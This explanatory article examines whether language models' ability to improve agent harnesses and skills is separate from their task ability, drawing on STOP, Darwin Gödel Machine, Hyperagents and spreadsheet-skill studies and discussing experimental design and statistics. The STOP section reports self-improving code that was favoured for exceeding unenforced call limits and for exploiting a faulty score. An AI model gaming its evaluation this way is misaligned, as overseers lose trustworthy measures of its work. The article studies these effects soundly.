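# Is improving a procedure a separate ability from performing the task? Evidence from language models, and whether the ability transfers

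## What it means for a language model to improve a procedure

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. When developers give it tools, such as a code interpreter or a file system, and let it act over many steps towards a goal, they call the result an agent. How well an agent works depends partly on the model and partly on the procedure around it, which includes the model's instructions, the tools it can call, and any checks on its answers before they go out. People have mostly written these procedures by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have also had language models write and revise them. This is meta-optimization, which means changing the procedure an agent uses for its tasks, as opposed to doing a task with a given procedure.

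In the inner loop, an agent performs tasks and is scored while its instructions stay the same. For example, SpreadsheetBench, a public collection of spreadsheet tasks, provides a workbook and a request. The agent writes code to inspect and edit the workbook, then returns a new one. *SkillGrad* (2026) describes how a scoring program then recalculates the formulas and compares the marked answer cells with a reference workbook.

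In the outer loop, a second program, usually a language model with a different prompt, reads the record of those attempts, works out what went wrong and edits the instructions. The agent then tries again. The faults are often mundane. In one run described in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026), the second model reviewed 15 failed attempts, with three successful ones for contrast. The agent had answered a question about arc elasticity without looking anything up and got -0.153, when the right answer was -1.162. On two other questions it had added a percent sign where the task required a bare number. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 323 corrections of this kind for spreadsheets and found that a few rules kept recurring, such as recalculating formulas after writing them and reading the values back, and checking the target cells before submitting. A model could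 probably recite most of these rules if asked, but the outer loop identifies which ones it fails to follow.

Improving a model's instructions can raise its accuracy substantially. In *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), one model worked on the tasks while another read the scored attempts, by default 40 at a time, and proposed at most four edits to a single instruction file. An edit stayed only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the working model, accuracy on new SpreadsheetBench tasks rose from 41.8% to 80.7%. Instructions that GPT-5.5 wrote from a description of the tasks, without seeing any attempts, reached only 43.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the cycle of attempts, edits and checks. Instructions written by an expert reached 72.9%.

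### The parts of an agent

The model's weights are the numbers that training has set, and they determine how the model responds to a given text. The harness is everything around the weights that shapes the work: prompts, tools, memory, skills and control code. A skill is a written procedure, stored as a file, that the agent can load while it works; in the form that Ni and colleagues use, it is a folder with one main document and, where needed, scripts and reference notes. Model and harness together, when they are solving tasks, make up the task agent. The improver is the model or program that revises a task agent. (Papers also call it the optimizer, evolver, reflector or meta agent, and many write "scaffold" for harness.)

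An improver can reword a prompt, add a rule to a skill, or rewrite the control code so that the agent checks its output or tries a second approach. It can also change the weights by training the model further on its own attempts. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) divides the literature into updates to the weights, which it describes as slow, costly and stable, and updates to the harness, which are quicker and easier to reverse. Most of the experiments that bear on whether improving is a separate ability keep the task agent's weights fixed, so any gain has to come from the harness or from chance. The improver also has its own procedure, which another program could in principle revise.

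Held-out tasks are tasks that were not used to make or choose the revision. An improver that has read a task can copy its answer into the instructions. An experimenter who tries twenty revisions and keeps the one with the best score has selected partly for luck, so the final score must come from tasks that were not used for that choice. Yang and colleagues therefore split their tasks into three parts: one for the improver to learn from, one for accepting or rejecting edits, and one for the reported score. *SkillGrad* omits the second part to save time and money, and tests its final skill on 120 tasks that the improver never saw.

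### A formula for an improver's quality

Let $M$ be a model with fixed weights, $h$ its original harness, and $r(M,h,x)$ the score on task $x$. An improver $I$ turns $h$ into a revised harness $h'$. Its quality is the average rise in score over a set $T$ of held-out tasks:

$$Q(I) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}\big(r(M,h',x)-r(M,h,x)\big)\right]$$

The expectation averages over two sources of randomness. The same improver writes a different file each time it runs, and the same agent does not always give the same answer with the same file. For GPT-5.5 on spreadsheets, Yang and colleagues estimate the expected difference as 80.7 − 41.8, or 38.9 points.

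The left side of the formula contains only $I$, but the right side contains $M$, $h$ and $T$, so an improver's quality is always its quality for some agent on some tasks. Ni and colleagues report that Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, which was written by humans, raised a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model from 27.7% to 48.3% on the verified SpreadsheetBench tasks but lowered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 19.0% to 9.7%. The starting score also matters, since an agent at 95% can gain at most five points. But agents with similar starting scores can still gain different amounts. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 start at 41.4% and 41.8% on SpreadsheetBench, and the method of Yang and colleagues added 21.1 points to the first and 38.9 to the second.

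### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Programs that revise their own methods are older than language models. Ren and colleagues trace them to systems such as EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code it could edit, but it depended heavily on its user to discard the bad ones. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would rewrite any part of itself as soon as it could prove that the rewrite would raise its expected reward. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to propose changes and a test score, instead of a user or a proof, to evaluate them.

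A task in STOP consists of a starting solution $s$, which is a short program, and a utility function $u$, which scores any program offered as a solution. The improver is also a program, which takes $u$, $s$ and access to a language model $L$ and returns a revised solution. The first version, called the seed improver, shows the model the current solution and a description of the scoring, asks for better versions, scores them and returns the best.

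Since the improver is itself a program, it can also have a score. Zelikman and colleagues call this score the meta-utility:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

An improver's score, $\hat{u}$, is the average score of the solutions it returns across all tasks in the set $D$. Improving the improver can then be treated as another task, in which the improver receives its own source code as the starting solution and $\hat{u}$ as the utility, so that round $t$ gives $I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$. The process changes only the code that calls GPT-4, not the model's weights.

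Unlike $Q$, the meta-utility does not subtract the score of the starting solution. This does not affect how improvers rank on a fixed set of tasks, because the missing term is the same for all of them. Across different tasks, however, a high meta-utility may reflect only a good starting solution.

The training task was learning parity with noise. A hidden rule picks out some of ten bit positions, and a string's label depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd, but a few of the labels are wrong. The solution program sees 100 labelled strings and must label 20 more. Over five runs with GPT-4, the average score on fresh instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, though not steadily in every run. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the unevenness partly to randomness in scoring and partly to a mismatch in goals, since a better improver of parity programs need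 not be better at improving itself. Each round used about 3,000 calls to GPT-4 per run. The model rewrote the improver to use known search methods, such as beam search (keep the best few attempts and extend each) and genetic algorithms.

They then took one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, and applied it unchanged to five new tasks. The scores are percentages, and the last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

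| New task | Starting solution | After seed improver | After improved improver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 | +12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 | +1.5 |
| 3-SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 | +53.9 |
| Maxcut (dividing a graph) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 | +15.5 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 | +22.4 |

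The improved version did better on all five. One reason to think this was more than parity tricks carrying over is that GPT-4's prompt during self-improvement included only the improver's code and the general form of the score, not the parity task. The parity task affected which versions were kept, but not what GPT-4 was asked to write.

Still, this is a single improver, chosen because it had done well, and the table gives no error ranges. All five tasks ask for a short Python function that a script can score almost at once, and one of them is the training task without the noise. The winning program only repeats its request at three sampling temperatures (settings that control how varied the model's output is) and keeps the highest-scoring result, so it may have won simply by drawing more candidates than the seed improver did. The parity task gives some indication of how much extra calls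 alone help. The seed improver scored about 61% on it, and a version that kept revising its best solution until it had used all its permitted calls scored 64.2%. Zelikman and colleagues report no such comparison for the five new tasks.

Only the score determined which programs counted as better, and it could be misleading. An early version of the parity score handled arrays incorrectly, so a program that returned its predictions in an unexpected shape achieved an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on calls, programs that exceeded them performed better, and the improver selected those programs.

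### Weaker models in STOP, and later systems

With weaker models, the average score fell as the loop ran. Zelikman and colleagues repeated the parity experiment 25 times with GPT-3.5, and only 12% of the runs improved the score by at least 3%. The average fell more gradually with Mixtral, an open-weight model from the company Mistral, partly because Mixtral's edits were mostly small and harmless, such as better documentation. A bad round can do lasting damage because the damaged improver writes the next version. In some GPT-3.5 runs, the selected improver returned whatever solution it received unchanged, so progress stopped.

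With the seed improver, GPT-3.5 scored 65% on parity and GPT-4 scored 61%, mainly because GPT-4 more often wrote ambitious solutions that ran out of time, such as a neural network that trained for a thousand epochs. So the model that did slightly better with a given procedure did worse at revising it. This looks like weak early evidence that the two abilities can be separate, because the lead was only four points on one task and was largely due to a time limit. GPT-3.5's ideas for improving the improver were also generally reasonable, but its code for them was too simple or wrong, which a lack of ordinary programming skill would explain.

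These results come from models that are now several generations old, and Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that STOP's programs were better than what experts could build by hand. Later systems that use the same idea include the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evolutionary search over agents that rewrite their own code, and Hyperagents, which makes the improvement mechanism itself editable.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) helps separate the levels by giving one DeepSeek model with fixed weights three jobs: playing text-based games through a harness, rewriting that harness, and rewriting the strategy that governs the rewriting. Average progress across five games was 18.9% with the original harness, 33.1% when the model could rewrite the harness, and 41.4% when it could also rewrite the strategy. Those figures come from the tasks it had practised on, with fresh random starts. On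 held-out puzzles from a sixth game, BabaIsAI, letting the model rewrite the strategy too made little difference. Two of the three puzzle families were already at or near a perfect score without it, which left little or no room for a gain. In the third, progress went from 34% to 36%, a difference far smaller than the spread between individual puzzles.

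## Three senses in which improving could be separate from doing

In the STOP experiments, GPT-3.5 was slightly better than GPT-4 at labelling bit strings but much worse at revising its own improver. Whether this makes improving a separate ability depends on what "separate" means. It can mean at least three different claims, and evidence for one may not settle the other two.

The *predictive* claim is that task scores do not determine improving scores. For each agent $a$ in a population, let $B(a)$ be its scores on a list of tasks, and let $Q(a)$ be the average held-out gain it produces as improver for a fixed set of other agents. The claim is true if agents with the same $B$ differ in $Q$ by more than measurement error would explain. How far the claim holds depends on the tasks and the population. For example, scores for debugging programs may predict $Q$ much better than scores for writing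 poems do.

The *componential* claim is that one part of a system improves the procedure and another performs the task, and that someone can replace the first part, which changes $Q$, without changing the second part or its score $B$. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a swap of this kind in *Hyperagents*. They moved only the revising program or only the task-solving program to a new domain, and nearly all of the benefit came from moving the revising program.

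The *acquisitional* claim is that an agent can learn to improve procedures without a matching gain in performing the task. Some course of learning takes the agent from $a$ to $a'$, where $Q(a')$ is higher than $Q(a)$ but $B(a')$ is about the same as $B(a)$. The learning may change the weights or only add notes or code. For example, STOP rewrote its improver while GPT-4's weights stayed fixed.

### Each claim without the others

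Suppose there are two families of models, and in both, further training raises task scores and improving scores at the same rate. One family has a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so when improving a procedure it can compare forty failed attempts, while the other can compare only ten. The tasks are short, so the longer window doesn't affect task scores. The predictive claim is true, because we can't predict a model's improving score from its task score without also knowing its family. The componential claim is false, because the same weights do both jobs and nobody can remove the advantage and install it in another model. The acquisitional claim is also false, because all training raises both scores together.

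The componential claim can be true when the other two are false. Suppose a firm sells agents that use one program to solve tasks and a separate program to revise the procedure. A customer can replace the revising program without replacing the task-solving one. In the firm's products, however, both programs always call the same model. Each new model raises the revising and task scores together, so one score predicts the other across those products. The only way the firm knows to improve the reviser is to install a better model, which also improves the task-solver.

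Suppose every developer gives its models the same training in revising agents. The training raises the improving score by ten points without changing the task score, and its effects are stored in the same weights that the models use for the tasks. The acquisitional claim is then true, but there is no separate part to swap. The task score also still predicts the improving score among released models, because every model gained the same ten points.

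The three senses are not fully independent. If a swap or a course in improving succeeds, it produces two agents with equal task scores but different improving scores. The predictive claim can then be false only in a population that excludes one of these agents, such as a set of released models without their earlier versions.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists treat two abilities as separate when they find a double dissociation, in which one patient with a brain injury is impaired in the first ability but not the second, and another patient shows the reverse. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the modern form of this standard to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who in 1955 discussed patients whose temporal lobe damage gave them trouble telling things apart by sight. If they could still do so by touch, that would be a one-way dissociation, which Teuber thought too weak because sight might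 simply be more vulnerable to that damage. He wanted a second patient, with an injury somewhere else, who had trouble telling things apart by touch but not by sight.

A one-way dissociation is easy to find in agents. Many models that solve tasks well will turn out to be poor at improving procedures, perhaps only because improving is harder, so a lack of general ability shows up there first. A double dissociation requires that agent X beat agent Y on the tasks and that Y beat X at improving the same third agent.

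This pattern would rule out the explanation that a single ability $p$ determines both scores, with $B = f(p)$ and $Q = g(p)$, if neither score ever falls as $p$ rises. X doing better on the tasks would mean that $p_X > p_Y$, but Y doing better at improving would mean that $p_Y > p_X$, which is a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves this in general form and credits the proof to Schmidt and Biafora.

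The proof compares two agents on the same measure. Comparing two measures within each agent ("X is better at tasks than at improving, and Y is the other way round") gives much weaker evidence. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) describe two imaginary patients who have kept 75% and 30% of the same mental resource. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, it stays high at first and then drops steeply as the loss grows. The patient with 75% does better on the second task, and the patient with 30% does better on the first. This looks like a double dissociation, although the patients differ only in how much of the resource they have lost.

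STOP's result has the right form, but the proof also requires that scores never fall as ability rises. That may not hold here, because the time limit on the parity task penalized GPT-4's more ambitious programs. If a more able model can score lower for that reason, one ability could account for both results.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both one-way and double dissociations. They proposed a stricter test called reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. Kadlec and van Rooij describe this pattern as sufficient to infer at least two processes. Showing it with agents would take at least three agents, X, Y and Z, with both scores rising from X to Y, and one rising while the other falls from Y to Z. This would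 rule out a single ability that steadily raises one score and steadily lowers the other, but not one where the task score first rises with ability and then falls, so a time limit like the one in STOP would still be a problem.

Noise can also produce a crossover, and a high correlation between the two scores can hide a real one. Bates and colleagues studied pairs of measures with correlations from 0.21 to 0.84 in patients at a hospital in Rome, and found that researchers who ignore the correlation may miss many patients with dissociations. When two scores are usually similar, a patient with middling but mismatched scores can be more unusual than one who is extreme on both. To call an agent's profile unusual, we therefore need to know how the two scores correlate across many agents, and three or four models are too few to show this.

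Even a clean double dissociation would not prove that two abilities depend on separate components. Davies argues that it supports that conclusion only as the best available explanation, which a better one could displace. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematically damaging a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations typically fail to reveal a system's actual modules. For agents, a double dissociation is therefore mainly evidence for the predictive claim. The componential claim needs no such inference, because a researcher can replace the improver in the software and run it again, which a neurologist cannot do with a patient.

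### Improving as one more task

A sceptic can argue that there is nothing to separate:

1. Improving an agent consists of reading the record of its attempts, diagnosing what went wrong, editing the harness and choosing which edits to keep.
2. Each of these is a task, with an input, an output and a standard of success.
3. An activity made up of tasks is itself a task.
4. So an agent that improves another agent is executing one more task, and needs no further kind of ability.

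Some systems in this field apply the conclusion literally. STOP runs its improver on the improver's own code, as it would on any other program. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) states that "self-improvement is fundamentally a coding task", because its agent improves by editing its own code repository.

The premises seem right, and keeping them in mind helps us avoid treating improvement as something mysterious. For example, weak programming alone may explain GPT-3.5's failures in STOP.

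But this conclusion doesn't establish whether scores on the task of improving can be predicted from scores on other tasks. Playing chess and translating Latin are both tasks, and nobody would infer a person's chess rating from their Latin. To refute the predictive claim, the sceptic also needs the premise that agents with equal scores on the usual tasks will have equal scores on improving. That may be true, but establishing it takes evidence beyond the fact that improving is a task. The argument also doesn't affect the other two claims, since people can put a task in a separate program or train a model on it separately.

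An agent that reads logs, diagnoses problems and edits well in separate tests may still fail to improve a procedure. If its diagnosis is wrong, even a skilful edit will be useless or harmful.

The sceptic can also add tasks to the list. Prediction should improve if the list includes log-reading, debugging and judging noisy experiments, and it becomes trivial if the list includes improving agents. So the predictive claim is only interesting for a list fixed beforehand, such as the coding and reasoning benchmarks that developers already report.

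### The alignment assumption

Self-improving coding agents depend on the alignment assumption, at least within programming. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that a higher score on coding benchmarks indicates better coding ability, and hence a better ability to self-modify. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. The parent examines its own benchmark logs, proposes a feature, and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit a codebase. Without the alignment assumption, there would be less reason to favour high scorers as parents.

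The assumption is plausible for part of the work. Benchmarks like SWE-bench give an agent a code repository and a description of a change to make. An agent that adds a feature to its own repository is doing the same sort of job. Deciding which feature to add is different, because benchmark problems already include the description. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that produces descriptions of changes to the agents, and the agents could not alter it.

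The assumption is harder to justify in the experiments on Polyglot, a benchmark of coding problems in several programming languages, because OpenAI's o3-mini solved the problems while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the self-modification. The two models shared only the harness, and o3-mini's scores decided which agents became parents. A change to the harness that helps o3-mini solve problems may not help Claude modify agents.

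*Hyperagents*, which extends the same system beyond coding, gives a hypothetical counterexample in which an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at modifying its own code. The strength of the example depends on how the agent got better. Adding a rhyming dictionary to its harness would improve its verse but not its code editing, whereas installing a stronger model might well improve both. The alignment assumption is therefore weaker when the weights are fixed and only the harness changes, as in both systems.

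### Metacognition

The sceptic treats improving as ordinary work, but Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that lasting self-improvement requires "intrinsic metacognitive learning". Metacognition is a person's monitoring and control of their own thinking and learning. For an agent, they divide it into knowledge (what it can do, what a task demands, which ways of learning exist), planning (what to learn next and how) and evaluation (whether the plan is working). It is intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions during learning, and extrinsic when people have fixed them in advance.

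Liu and van der Schaar base their case on two ways a fixed loop can fail. First, the tasks may change. A method that trains a model on its own correct solutions needs a way to tell which solutions are correct, and it may not help an agent that must learn fine motor skills. Second, the agent may outgrow the loop. They cite work in which self-improvement lost its effect as models' ability to produce solutions grew faster than their ability to check them. In either case, a person has to redesign the procedure unless the agent can do so itself.

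They also give a reason to expect transfer. Reflection on learning uses a record of progress, which can look much the same whether the agent is learning to reason or to navigate, so the same method could in principle work in many domains.

The evidence is thin so far. Of the three systems that Liu and van der Schaar examine, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, supports their hypothesis best. It chooses its own challenges and did better than a curriculum designed by experts, though the way it acquires skills is fixed. But the three systems differ in domain and purpose as well as in who controls the learning, and Liu and van der Schaar say that their hypothesis still needs rigorous, systematic study. Fixed loops can also produce large gains. One built by Yang and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-5.5's accuracy on spreadsheets, although a single gain in one domain does not refute a claim about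 sustained improvement across many.

The position is about who controls the learning, so it is compatible with any answer about separability. An agent might direct its own learning with the same abilities it uses for everything else, or its improver might be a separate program that follows a schedule written by people. One test that Liu and van der Schaar suggest would bear on the predictive claim if researchers carried it out. It would score the metacognitive functions one at a time, for example whether an agent estimates a task's difficulty correctly or picks the best way to learn it. They note that this is hard, because the tester has to know whether a better choice was available.

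### Four parts of improving

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, offer a breakdown that is easier to test. They used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules the player has to discover. A model wrote a complete harness for playing the games, received the records from five of them, and revised the harness twice, while twenty other games served only for measurement. They separate four capabilities:

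- constructing a harness that runs;
- repairing it when it crashes or cannot communicate with the game;
- turning the record of play into a concrete update;
- selecting updates that also help on games outside that record.

They write that "the first three do not imply the fourth," and their study shows this. All 54 revisions targeted a problem that the records supported and passed their operational checks, but some lowered the score on the held-out games.

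Construction and repair look like ordinary programming, so coding benchmarks should predict them fairly well. Turning evidence into an update also requires diagnosis. For example, one model found that its harness was hitting a limit on decisions and using its memory poorly, so it changed how the harness budgeted actions and stored notes.

Selection is less like anything in a normal benchmark. The improver must use a few noisy scores to predict how a changed agent will do on tasks that nobody has run, and sometimes the right decision is to change nothing. If task scores fail to predict improving scores, selection is probably the first place to look for the reason.

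Lehmann and Vahdati distinguish proposing a revision from deciding whether to deploy it. A model need not make the second decision. In the system of Yang and colleagues, a few lines of code make it, so some of the gain that a reader might credit to the model's skill at improving comes from this acceptance rule.

### Hard cases

An improver can succeed by recalling published designs. The search methods that GPT-4 added in STOP, for example, are in textbooks. This counts as improving under the definition of $Q$, since the gain is real wherever the design came from. But it is weak evidence that the model can turn a record of failures into an update, and it gives little reason to expect success in a domain with no published designs. When Yang and colleagues withheld the record of failures in a test with spreadsheets, most of the gain disappeared, so general recall cannot explain the part that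 was lost. This check is imperfect, because a failed attempt might prompt a model to recall a known remedy. Lehmann and Vahdati also warn that their games are public and that some models may have been trained on them. They would need unpublished games to test for this directly.

An improver may help other agents but not itself, because $Q$ is relative to the agent. It may have no room left to improve, or it may write sound advice but fail to follow it. In a partial cross-check by Lehmann and Vahdati, harnesses built by GPT-5.6 Sol did not help two other models, Terra and Luna, because those models' own play held them back. A test in which a model improves only itself measures two abilities at once, writing improvements and using them, so a low score does not show which is missing.

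An improver's gains can also come from luck over many tries, including luck in the measurement. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same twenty games, its score varied with a standard deviation of about 4 points. If fifty identical harnesses each had one such run, and the scores followed a normal distribution, the best score would on average be about 9 points above the mean. Retesting the top-scoring harness on fresh tasks removes this false gain.

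An improver can also get lucky with its edits. One that makes changes almost at random will sometimes make a good one, and if a reliable test picks it out, the held-out gain is real. Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of being a real improvement. The chance of at least one in $k$ tries is $1 - 0.95^k$, which is 92% for fifty tries. An improver with a 20% chance per edit is almost certain to find one in fifty. The two look nearly the same after fifty tries, although the second is four times as likely to succeed on a single try. *Hyperagents* uses a measure called imp@50, the gain of the best agent among up to fifty. The experimenters select that agent by its score on separate validation tasks. Every improver gets the same number of tries, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it can hide large differences in how likely each edit is to help. Plotting the gain against $k$ would show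 these differences.

The lucky improver does improve agents, but the improvement comes from the combination of a generator, a test and up to fifty attempts.

### The weights or the whole system

Lehmann and Vahdati measure the capability of the complete system, model and harness together. This seems right for improving, because the ability depends on both the weights and the code. In STOP, new improver code raised scores while the GPT-4 weights stayed the same, but scores declined when GPT-3.5 started from the same seed improver.

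Researchers can still test where a particular difference comes from by changing either the model or the harness and holding the other fixed. The two contributions need not add up, however, since a file of notes on past failures may help only a model that consults it. Some of the ability may also lie in the loop that people wrote around the model and harness. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, the agents could rewrite their own improvement procedure, but a fixed program chose the parent agents and ran the evaluations.

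Whether a learned method transfers depends partly on where it is stored. People can copy a method stored in text or code to another model within minutes, though that model may not be able to use it. A method stored in a model's weights is available wherever that model works, but another model can acquire it only through training.

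## How an experiment can tell the two abilities apart

Suppose an agent revises its own harness and its score rises from 50% to 60%. The size of that gain depends on how good the revision is, how well the agent uses it, and how much room the starting score left for improvement. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, point out that evaluations of self-improving agents typically pair one improver with one agent and report the total gain. Repeating such a test makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't show how much each factor contributed. To separate the improver's contribution from the agent's, an experimenter has to change the improver while keeping the agent the same, and change the agent while keeping the improver the same.

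### A crossed design

A crossed design pairs every improver with every task agent and needs at least two of each. In this example, with invented numbers, agents A and B start at 60% and 30%, and each writes revisions for itself and for the other.

| | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 60 | 30 |
| After A's revisions | 66 (+6) | 42 (+12) |
| After B's revisions | 65 (+5) | 41 (+11) |

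A's revisions helped both agents more than B's did, with an average gain of 9 points compared with 8. An experimenter who tested only self-improvement would probably conclude that B is the better improver, because B gained 11 points from its own revisions and A gained only 6 from its own. B gained more because it was the easier agent to help, whoever wrote the revisions.

To separate the contributions, write the gain of agent $a$ with improver $i$ as

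$$\Delta(a,i) = m + u_a + v_i + w_{ai}$$

where $m$ is the average gain, $u_a$ is how much more than average agent $a$ gains, $v_i$ is how much more than average improver $i$ adds, and $w_{ai}$ is anything peculiar to the pair. Here $m$ is 8.5, $u$ is −3 for A and +3 for B, $v$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and every $w$ is zero. B's lead in self-improvement is then

$$\Delta(B,B)-\Delta(A,A) = (u_B-u_A)+(v_B-v_A) = 6-1 = 5$$

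The self-improvement test gives only the 5, which could also have come from two agents that are equally easy to help, with B five points better at improving. If models wrote the best notes for themselves, the pair term $w$ would be positive wherever a model revised its own harness. The averages would not show this, so the full table is worth publishing along with them.

Four scores are also far too few to establish a one-point lead. If each score has a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between 9 and 8 has a standard error of 4 points. Each cell would need 64 independent repetitions to reduce that error to half a point, and each repetition should include writing a new revision.

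An experiment can assign different models to improve the procedure and perform the task, either before or after the revision is written. Lin and colleagues paired each of seven improvers with each of three agents, and the improver worked from the attempts of the agent it was improving. Lehmann and Vahdati instead took finished harnesses and changed the model that played through them. With harnesses that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only one or two points more than Sonnet did, and about 25 points less than Sol did with its own. So the harnesses were limiting Sonnet's score. But Sonnet had never seen Sol's failures, so this is a test of product transfer, and Sonnet might have done better if it had built a harness for Sol.

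The crossed design is the natural test of the predictive claim, that task scores do not determine improving scores. Each model tries to improve the same agents and receives an improving score $Q$, which the experimenter can compare with the model's own task scores $B$. The sample size for that comparison is the number of models, however many tasks each one attempts. With seven models, an observed correlation of zero between $B$ and $Q$ is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.75 to 0.75. Because the experimenter changes the improver and keeps the task agent the same, the design can also support the componential claim for a system that runs two separate models. It does not show that a single model contains a separable part for improving.

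### Gains as a share of headroom

Agent A could gain at most 40 points and agent B 70. Dividing each gain by this headroom makes the comparison fairer. With scores between 0 and 1, a starting score $s_0$ and a final score $s_1$, the share is

$$g = \frac{s_1-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, call this the normalized gain and use it to compare improvers across benchmarks. For the invented example it gives:

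| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's revisions | 15.0% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| B's revisions | 12.5% | 15.7% | 14.1% |

B's lead in self-improvement nearly disappears when gains are measured as a share of the room to improve. B gained 11 points to A's 6, but the shares are 15.7% for B and 15.0% for A. B was easy to help mostly because it had more room to improve. But B is still slightly ahead, so normalizing a self-improvement test would not have identified A as the better improver. The crossed design was needed to show that, and A's lead there is about as large in shares as in points.

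The choice of scale also affects whether an improver seems to suit a particular agent. A's revisions beat B's by exactly one point for both agents, but measured in shares, the lead is 2.5 percentage points for agent A and 1.4 for agent B, so a pair effect appears only in shares.

Normalizing assumes that a perfect score is possible. If a fifth of the tasks had faulty answer keys and nobody could score above 80, A's six points would be 30% of its real headroom and B's eleven points would be 22%, which reverses their order in self-improvement. Normalized gains also become unstable near the top of the scale, where an agent at 95% that loses two points has a normalized gain of −40%. Ursekar and colleagues avoided the largest distortions by choosing task-agent models that would start in the middle of the range.

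### The best of ten worthless revisions

Suppose an improver writes ten variants of a harness, none of which changes the agent's true score, and the experimenter runs each once. The measured scores are normally distributed around the true score with a standard deviation of 4 points, close to the spread Lehmann and Vahdati found when they reran one unchanged harness.

The probability that a given variant scores less than $x$ points above the true score is $\Phi(x/4)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. All ten do so with probability $\Phi(x/4)^{10}$. This equals one half when $\Phi(x/4) = 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$, which gives $x/4 \approx 1.5$ and $x \approx 6$. So half the time, the best of ten worthless variants looks at least 6 points better than the original. The average is slightly higher:

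$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = 4\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{9}\,dz \approx 4\times 1.54 \approx 6.2$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. With a hundred variants the false gain would average about 10 points. Scoring each of the ten variants three times and averaging would reduce it to about 3.6.

In practice, some variants are better than others. If their true scores also varied, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring of ten would appear 7.7 points above the average variant. About 2.8 of those points would be real and 4.9 would be luck. Picking the top scorer is still a sensible way to choose a harness, but its score is a bad estimate of how good it is.

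The way an ability is defined can introduce the same effect. Lin and colleagues measure an agent's ability to benefit from revisions as its highest gain with any of three improvers. If the three were equally good and the errors independent, the highest measured gain would exceed the true gain by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. Pass-or-fail scores are noisiest near 50%, so this would inflate the results of agents in the middle of the range more than those of agents near the top or bottom.

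### Controls

Each of these controls rules out an explanation of a gain that has little to do with skill at revising.

| Control | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fresh test tasks | The improver copied answers, wrote rules that fit only the practice tasks, or had a lucky variant chosen |
| Equal budgets | One method had more attempts, tokens or time |
| Repeated scoring | The revised agent had one good run |
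| Resampling or best-of-n with the original harness | Extra attempts would have raised the score without any revision |
| Revision without a record of attempts | The improver wrote down general knowledge and did not need the evidence |
| A starting harness with readable output | The revision only fixed the format of the answers |

Testing on fresh tasks guards against overfitting as well as luck. In the study by Lehmann and Vahdati, two rounds of revision raised the average score by 8.4 points on the five games the improvers had studied, but by only 2.8 on twenty others. The two groups of games had similar scores beforehand. Nobody had picked the best of several variants, so the selection effect cannot explain the difference. The revisions seem to have partly fitted the five games, which rerunning the revised harnesses on those games would not have revealed.

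Giving methods equal budgets in one unit can leave them with unequal budgets in another. *RoboPhD* (2026) gives three search methods the same starting agent, the same information and 1,500 evaluations each. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) compares methods at equal numbers of generations and again at equal numbers of tokens, because one method may use more tokens per generation than another. The finished agent's running costs also matter. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the reliability gains in its evolved agents came with higher deployment costs. Giving the original agent the same larger budget per task would test whether the extra spending alone explains such a gain.

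Under an equal budget, some gains are too small to distinguish from chance. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) reports success rates of 65.7% for an evolved harness and 64.2% for the original on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Their outcomes differed on only four tasks. The evolved harness succeeded on three of these and the original on one.

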